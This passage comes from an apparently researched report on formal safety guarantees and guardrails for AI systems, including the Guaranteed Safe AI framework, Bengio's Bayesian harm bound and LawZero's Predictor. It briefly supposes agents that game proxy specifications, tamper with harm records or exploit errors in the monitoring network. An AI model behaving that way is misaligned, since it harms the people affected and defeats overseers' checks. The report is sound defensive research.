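Blocking the right calls does not ensure a good outcome either. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on τ-bench in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agent-C's much higher utility on the same benchmark suggests that this loss is avoidable. Agent-C probably does better partly because it gives the model explanations of its failures and further attempts. MENTOR also gives the model a permitted next step, such as checking the distance before booking.

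### Letting models write the rules

Language models increasingly write the rules as well as judge the predicates, which adds another source of error. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had much better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail rules. An agent using the model's rules reached 100% conformance and 42.1% utility, the same as with handwritten rules. The researchers had given the model a worked example and a list of available database checks, so it did not have to invent predicates.

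MENTOR uses one model to translate a policy manual into formal rules and another to write sample traces and mark each one as compliant or not. A program compares these marks with the formal rules' verdicts and sends disagreements back for revision. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that final agreement is only some evidence that the translation is correct. If both models misread a sentence in the manual in the same way, the marks and verdicts would still match.

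### Vision-language models and missing concepts

For robots, the input being judged is often an image. Vision-language models can misjudge even simple predicates, as Gemma 4 often did with "window fully open" in the robot-arm experiments.

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, give the vision-language model a narrower job. Their system learns a task from a video of a person, an animal or another robot. The model watches the video and lists the events in it, using a fixed vocabulary. For handling objects, this consists of 11 predicates, including "near", "grasped", "at goal" and "open". In a second step, the model turns the list into formulas such as

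F[0, H] (near ∧ F[0, h] engaged),

which requires the robot to get near the object within time H and to engage it within a further time h.

The vision-language model may not choose any numbers. The distance that counts as "near" and the lengths of H and h depend on the robot, so the program fits these values to recordings of successful robot runs. It uses 70% of the recordings for fitting and the other 30% to discard formulas that successful runs do not satisfy. When the robot trains, software uses measured positions to compute whether the predicates the model selected, such as "near", are true.

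If something important in the video has no predicate in the vocabulary, the model must list it in a separate field for missing concepts and may not create a new predicate. This rule addresses the kind of gap that contributed to the Uber crash, where the software had no goal label for a jaywalking pedestrian. Developers can then extend the vocabulary before anyone relies on the formulas, but only if the model detects that the concept is missing.

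On four object-handling tasks, robots trained with these formulas reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of runs and were still there at the end in 67.0%, compared with 81.5% and 59.5% for robots trained with the tasks' standard reward functions. These results show that the formulas are useful for training, but they are weaker evidence that the predicates have the right meaning. The program fits the thresholds only to successful runs, which show the distances that occur when a robot succeeds but not the distance at which "near" stops being true, which a safety rule would need.

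## Harm as a predicate in guaranteed safe AI proposals

The most ambitious proposals for formal guarantees, which their supporters call guaranteed safe AI, depend on the predicate "harm". A robot's software can compute "near" from measured positions once someone has chosen a distance, but "harm" has no comparable measurement. The proposals are meant for systems that may become more capable than people and act in almost any setting. A rule for such a system may have to be as broad as "do not harm anyone", and a person or a program has to decide which situations break it.

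### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in an advanced system, because testers can miss serious failures and a powerful system will create situations that no test covered. Their framework has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

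A water company might use an AI agent to choose the chemicals for treating drinking water. The world model would describe how each chemical reacts with the water and the pipes, and how the water affects the people who drink it. The specification might limit the probability that anyone is harmed. The verifier would check each plan before the pumps carry it out.

In the formal definition, a policy π chooses each action based on the observations and actions so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because some probabilities are unknown. For example, the model can list what a person might do without assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and the verifier must then check them all. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between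 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per second and ε = 0.01%, this gives 99.4% for a minute and 70% for an hour. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. However, 60 one-minute approvals still give 70% for the hour, unless the new checks find and correct errors in the model.

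### Where trained networks enter the framework

The water company's agent receives sensor readings, but the specification concerns the actual condition of the water and the people. A trained network may have to infer the current state from the readings, and if it infers wrongly, even a correct proof may not apply to the real situation. The formal definition allows for this because the policy receives observations and the world model describes which observations each state produces. The proof therefore covers perception to the extent that engineers can model the sensors. This is feasible for an acidity meter, but a camera would need a model of the images it can produce, like those for the taxiing aircraft.

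Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. They propose inferring such facts from data while allowing conservatively for uncertainty.

Trained networks may also have to label states as harmful or not. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree about edge cases. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

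A measurable substitute for harm can fail when a capable system optimises against it. If the specification limits only the lead in the water, an agent trying to cut costs might choose a chemical that releases a different toxic metal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The paper ranks specifications by how much safety each would provide if developers implemented it successfully. The table's last column adds what would determine whether "harm" applies.

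| Level | Specification | What determines whether "harm" applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system | The judges' intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A rule in natural language | A black-box AI system |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Definitions of those properties, such as a minimum distance |
| 4 | Formal logic with neural components for some human concepts | Trained networks |
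| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The audited definitions |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | The handwritten definitions |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | The encoding |

Level 4 uses learned labellers, much like the guardrails for language-model agents that rely on judged predicates. It ranks above level 3 because it can express more of what people mean by safety. But the ranking assumes that each level works as intended, so it leaves out the networks' labelling errors. A level 3 rule about a measured distance may give a far more reliable guarantee than a level 4 rule about harm.

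World models have a similar scale, from a trained black-box simulator at level 1, through causal models that experts have fully audited at level 3, to verified abstractions of physical law at level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A system can combine levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of society. A rigorous sensor model can describe how a camera responds to light, but the system still needs a way to determine from the image whether a person is in danger.

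### An upper bound on the probability of harm

If nobody knows the correct world model, a verifier can consider many candidates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls each candidate a theory. Every theory predicts the data and gives a probability for the binary variable H, which is 1 if an action causes harm and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule turns a theory's prior probability, its weight before any data, into a posterior probability, which rises when the theory predicts the data well.

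Averaging the theories' predictions could be dangerous, because a correct theory that predicts harm may be outvoted. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep theory i if

P(i | data) ≥ α × (total posterior of theory i and all theories ranked above it).

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. Let i* be the true theory and P(i*) its prior probability. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

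P(H = 1 | true theory) ≤ highest P(H = 1 | theory i) among the theories kept.

The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the data never push the posterior of the true theory below δP(i*). This bound is greater than α, and the right-hand side of the test for keeping a theory is never greater than α. The true theory therefore always passes the test, and the highest estimate among the theories kept is at least as high as the true theory's. A guardrail can then block any action for which the highest estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

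The result requires exact posteriors and a countable set of theories that includes the true one with a positive prior, but the data need not be independent. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed distribution. After enough observations, the single theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm is sufficient. The theorem gives no bound on the number of observations needed.

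The guardrails were tested on a simulated gambling machine that has ten arms and explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. An agent could pull up to 25 arms in a run and started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts. For the bound to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.005%. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so agents rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, they died often. For values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories.

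Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%. Harm also needed no interpretation in the experiment, because the software defined it exactly as a payout above the limit.

### When every theory misreads "harm"

Suppose the water company's agent proposes a cheaper chemical. The company wants the water never to make anyone ill, but its records count an illness as harm only if it begins within a week. Three theories of the chemistry remain plausible, and all use the records' definition of harm.

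| Theory | Posterior | Illness within a week | Illness at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 0.4% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 0.8% | 40% |

With α = 1%, the guardrail keeps all three theories. Their highest probability of "harm" is 0.8%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the guardrail permits the chemical. Yet even the most optimistic theory gives a 20% chance of illness at some point. The bound is correct for illness within a week, but that is not the bound the company wanted.

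Bengio and colleagues assume that the posterior also covers different interpretations of the safety specification. Suppose the intended meaning has a probability of 1% and the records' meaning 99%, whichever theory of the chemistry is true. The most probable combination that includes the intended meaning pairs it with theory A and has a probability of 0.7%. With α = 1%, the guardrail still discards this combination and permits the chemical. With α = 0.5%, the guardrail keeps the combination, which raises the upper bound to 20%, and blocks the chemical. If the intended meaning had no prior probability at all, no value of α would help.

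Further data might not help either. As long as all recorded cases fit both meanings equally well, the relative probabilities of the meanings stay the same. Once a slow illness goes unrecorded, the data count against the intended meaning. Suppose a case has a 90% chance of being recorded as harm under the intended meaning and a 1% chance under the other. If it is not recorded as harm, the probability of the intended meaning falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

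Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem for an agent that might tamper with the recording of harm. With a small enough α, both meanings of harm are very likely to remain in the set until the recording first fails. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail may be able to block the first attempt. This helps the water company less, because its records omit slow illnesses from the start and each omission makes the intended meaning less plausible.

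The paper leaves for future work the process that supplies information about harm. It also lists two related open problems: how to turn a specification in ordinary language into a variable such as H, and how to correct for errors in the network that estimates the posteriors. An agent might learn to exploit those errors.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first premise is that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers used formal verification to look for internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. A guarantee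 about the world therefore needs a formal model of its relevant parts.

He then argues that the rules for such a model are missing. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Even complete rules would need data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of scientists at Google who mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. A map of a whole brain at the same level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

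*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the framework, answers these points. It accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a conservative model must include everything that could really happen, but may also include things that could not.

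For viruses, the reply proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. This would involve modelling a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

This answers Dickson's claim that a safety guarantee needs a simulation of the entire body, but it does not show that the smaller model is feasible. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the advances in biology that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The check also replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell", which leaves out some kinds of harm. Dickson mentions that somebody could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A virus that destroys crops would also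 pass the check.

A conservative model does not need a complete map of a brain or a body, because it can start from a range of possible states. This is a good answer to the objection about data, but the range must still contain the true state. If a water company assumes that its pipes contain at most a certain amount of lead, a proof from that assumption does not apply to a district with more. Guarantees based on perception contracts also depend on whether the assumed range is correct.

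Conservative models also become useless if they have to allow for too many possible outcomes. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build one for human psychology. If the model allows that a person might do anything after reading a message, the verifier has to reject every message. The post itself concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on individual behaviour. It recommends domains with well-understood science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Restricting the approach to such domains accepts Dickson's point about misinformation and defends a narrower claim.

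Another reply relies on checks during operation. A runtime monitor compares observations with the world model's predictions, and the system switches to a more cautious controller if they don't match. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the advanced controller will keep the system in states from which the cautious one can recover. This proof needs to cover only a few steps ahead, which helps with Dickson's complaint that guarantees may hold only for short periods.

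Such monitoring is useful because the guarantee depends on the model being correct, and a monitor can detect some cases in which it is not. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooks this in saying that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is therefore a partial answer to Dickson's concern about incomplete rules, provided that the error shows up in the observations early enough and the cautious controller is itself safe. It does not help if the sensors miss the problem. The water company's monitor would find nothing wrong with a chemical that causes illness years later, because every reading would match the model.

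Dickson also objects that people cannot fully specify harm. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. The reply is to specify physical states the system may not enter, such as a grid frequency outside a certain range, instead of trying to capture everything people value. This is the best answer to the vagueness of "harm", because engineers can define and measure such states. Its weakness is Goodhart's law, since a system optimized to avoid those states may still cause harms they don't cover. The specification is less likely to miss a serious harm when the domain is narrow and the system has few ways to affect people.

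### Candidate definitions of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues include a more general definition in an appendix, based on causal models. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model has a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

- The outcome's utility is below the default.
- A different action would have led to an outcome with a higher utility.

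A medical case shows how the definition of harm affects which actions count as harmful. A patient has a badly infected leg and will die without treatment. Amputation would save the patient's life, and a new drug would cure the infection completely. The table compares the causal definition with two simpler ones. One counts any loss of a leg or a life as harm, and the other counts an action as harmful only if it makes such a loss more likely than doing nothing would.

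| Action | Utility | Loss of leg or life | Loss more likely than with no treatment | Causal, default 0.5 | Causal, default 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Amputation | 0.6 | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Drug | 1 | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |

When actions are compared with doing nothing, neglect never counts as harm, and in this example neither does an unnecessary amputation. Under the first definition, amputation is harmful even when no drug exists and the only alternative is death. The causal definition handles that case better because no other action would have had a better outcome, so amputation causes no harm at either default.

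Under the causal definition, two patients can be in exactly the same condition after an amputation even though only one of them has been harmed, because the drug would have worked for that patient and not for the other. A labelling function that receives only the final state cannot distinguish them. It would need a causal model that predicts what would have happened if they had been given the drug.

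Uncertainty makes the default even more important. Suppose the drug has a 40% chance of curing the patient, and the patient dies if it fails. With a default of 0.9, amputation causes harm with probability 40%, because the drug would have worked with that probability. The drug causes harm with probability 60%, and doing nothing causes harm with probability 100%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would block all three options, and the patient would die. With a default of 0.5, amputation causes no harm, so the guardrail permits it. Neither the causal model nor the patient's medical data determines which default is right.

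Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as only a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model would be very difficult. As an alternative, they mention defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge the outcome. This could account for context, but a system would have to predict the group's judgement, so the definition again depends on a learned model.

### Safeguarded AI after its change of course

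Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described in this report. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in important parts of the economy, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it was ending the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to a toolkit for formal modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems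 and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Nora Ammann is now director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to rapid AI progress and the reduced likelihood of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme runs until the end of 2027. It still plans to move from software to physical systems such as energy and transport as its tools mature.

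The change also makes the labelling problem easier for now, although ARIA does not give this as a reason. Dalrymple proposed several applications, including a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which data may pass between computers. A firewall can read a message's address exactly, whereas a controller for a water plant has to infer the state of the pipes from sensors. A proof about the firewall still depends on the specification and the hardware, but it may not need a learned labeller.

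The thesis's view of specification resembles one of Dickson's arguments. Dickson accepts that AI can help with proofs but says the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier to scale, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, as well as research on how affected groups can agree on acceptable risks.

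One form of specification in the thesis sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. As the medical case shows, the result depends on which outcomes count as harmful and whether doing nothing is a sensible baseline. It often is for a power grid that is already stable, but not for a patient who needs treatment.

The thesis covers perception in much less detail. None of its four areas of work on tools is devoted to inferring the state of the world from sensor data. The closest item is runtime monitoring, which would check whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model and report anomalies that might affect safety.

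### LawZero's Predictor

Bengio's group has continued its work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with a design called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, is meant to estimate the probability that a statement is true without pursuing goals of its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the plan to use such a system as a guardrail for any AI agent, however it was built.

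LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Predictor that takes a statement in natural language and returns a probability. A guardrail could use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to harm someone. This removes the need for a handwritten formula for harm, but the Predictor then has to interpret the word "harm".

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out LawZero's safety case in what it calls semi-formal arguments for the accuracy of the Predictor's predictions and the safety of its outputs. Both rely on the Predictor being honest, meaning that its answers approximate the correct Bayesian posterior given the training data. LawZero also designs the training to give the Predictor no feedback about the consequences of its predictions, which is meant to remove any incentive to influence events.

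Before training, a program called the contextualization engine sorts statements in the source material into two kinds. It records statements from most ordinary sources as communication acts, which say that somebody made a claim and include details such as the source and date. It records only some statements as facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record that the company said so, and the Predictor has to infer separately whether the product is safe.

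Sorting statements into facts and claims is itself a labelling step, and one of its two possible errors is more dangerous than the other. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being safe, and the company would call it safe with probability 95% if it were and 80% if it were not. The company's claim should then raise the probability of safety only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%. If the engine wrongly enters the claim as a fact, the probability becomes 100%. Entering a fact as a claim only weakens the evidence. By default, the engine treats most sources as claims, so its errors are more likely to be the less dangerous kind.

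Some statements are easy to label as true or false. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* gives "humans breathe oxygen" as an example of a true training statement and "the earth is flat" as a false one. "This product is harmful" is harder to label, because people may agree on everything the product does and still disagree about whether to call it harmful.

Recording who made a claim also does not show what the speaker meant. If a company, its regulator and its customers all call a product safe when it causes no accidents in the first year, the Predictor can discount the company's bias and still estimate only the risk of first-year accidents. Other texts may use "safe" more broadly, and the Predictor could learn from them that the word has several meanings. A cautious guardrail would then have to check the probability of harm under each plausible meaning,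 as in the water company's case, and would block more actions as the number of meanings grew.
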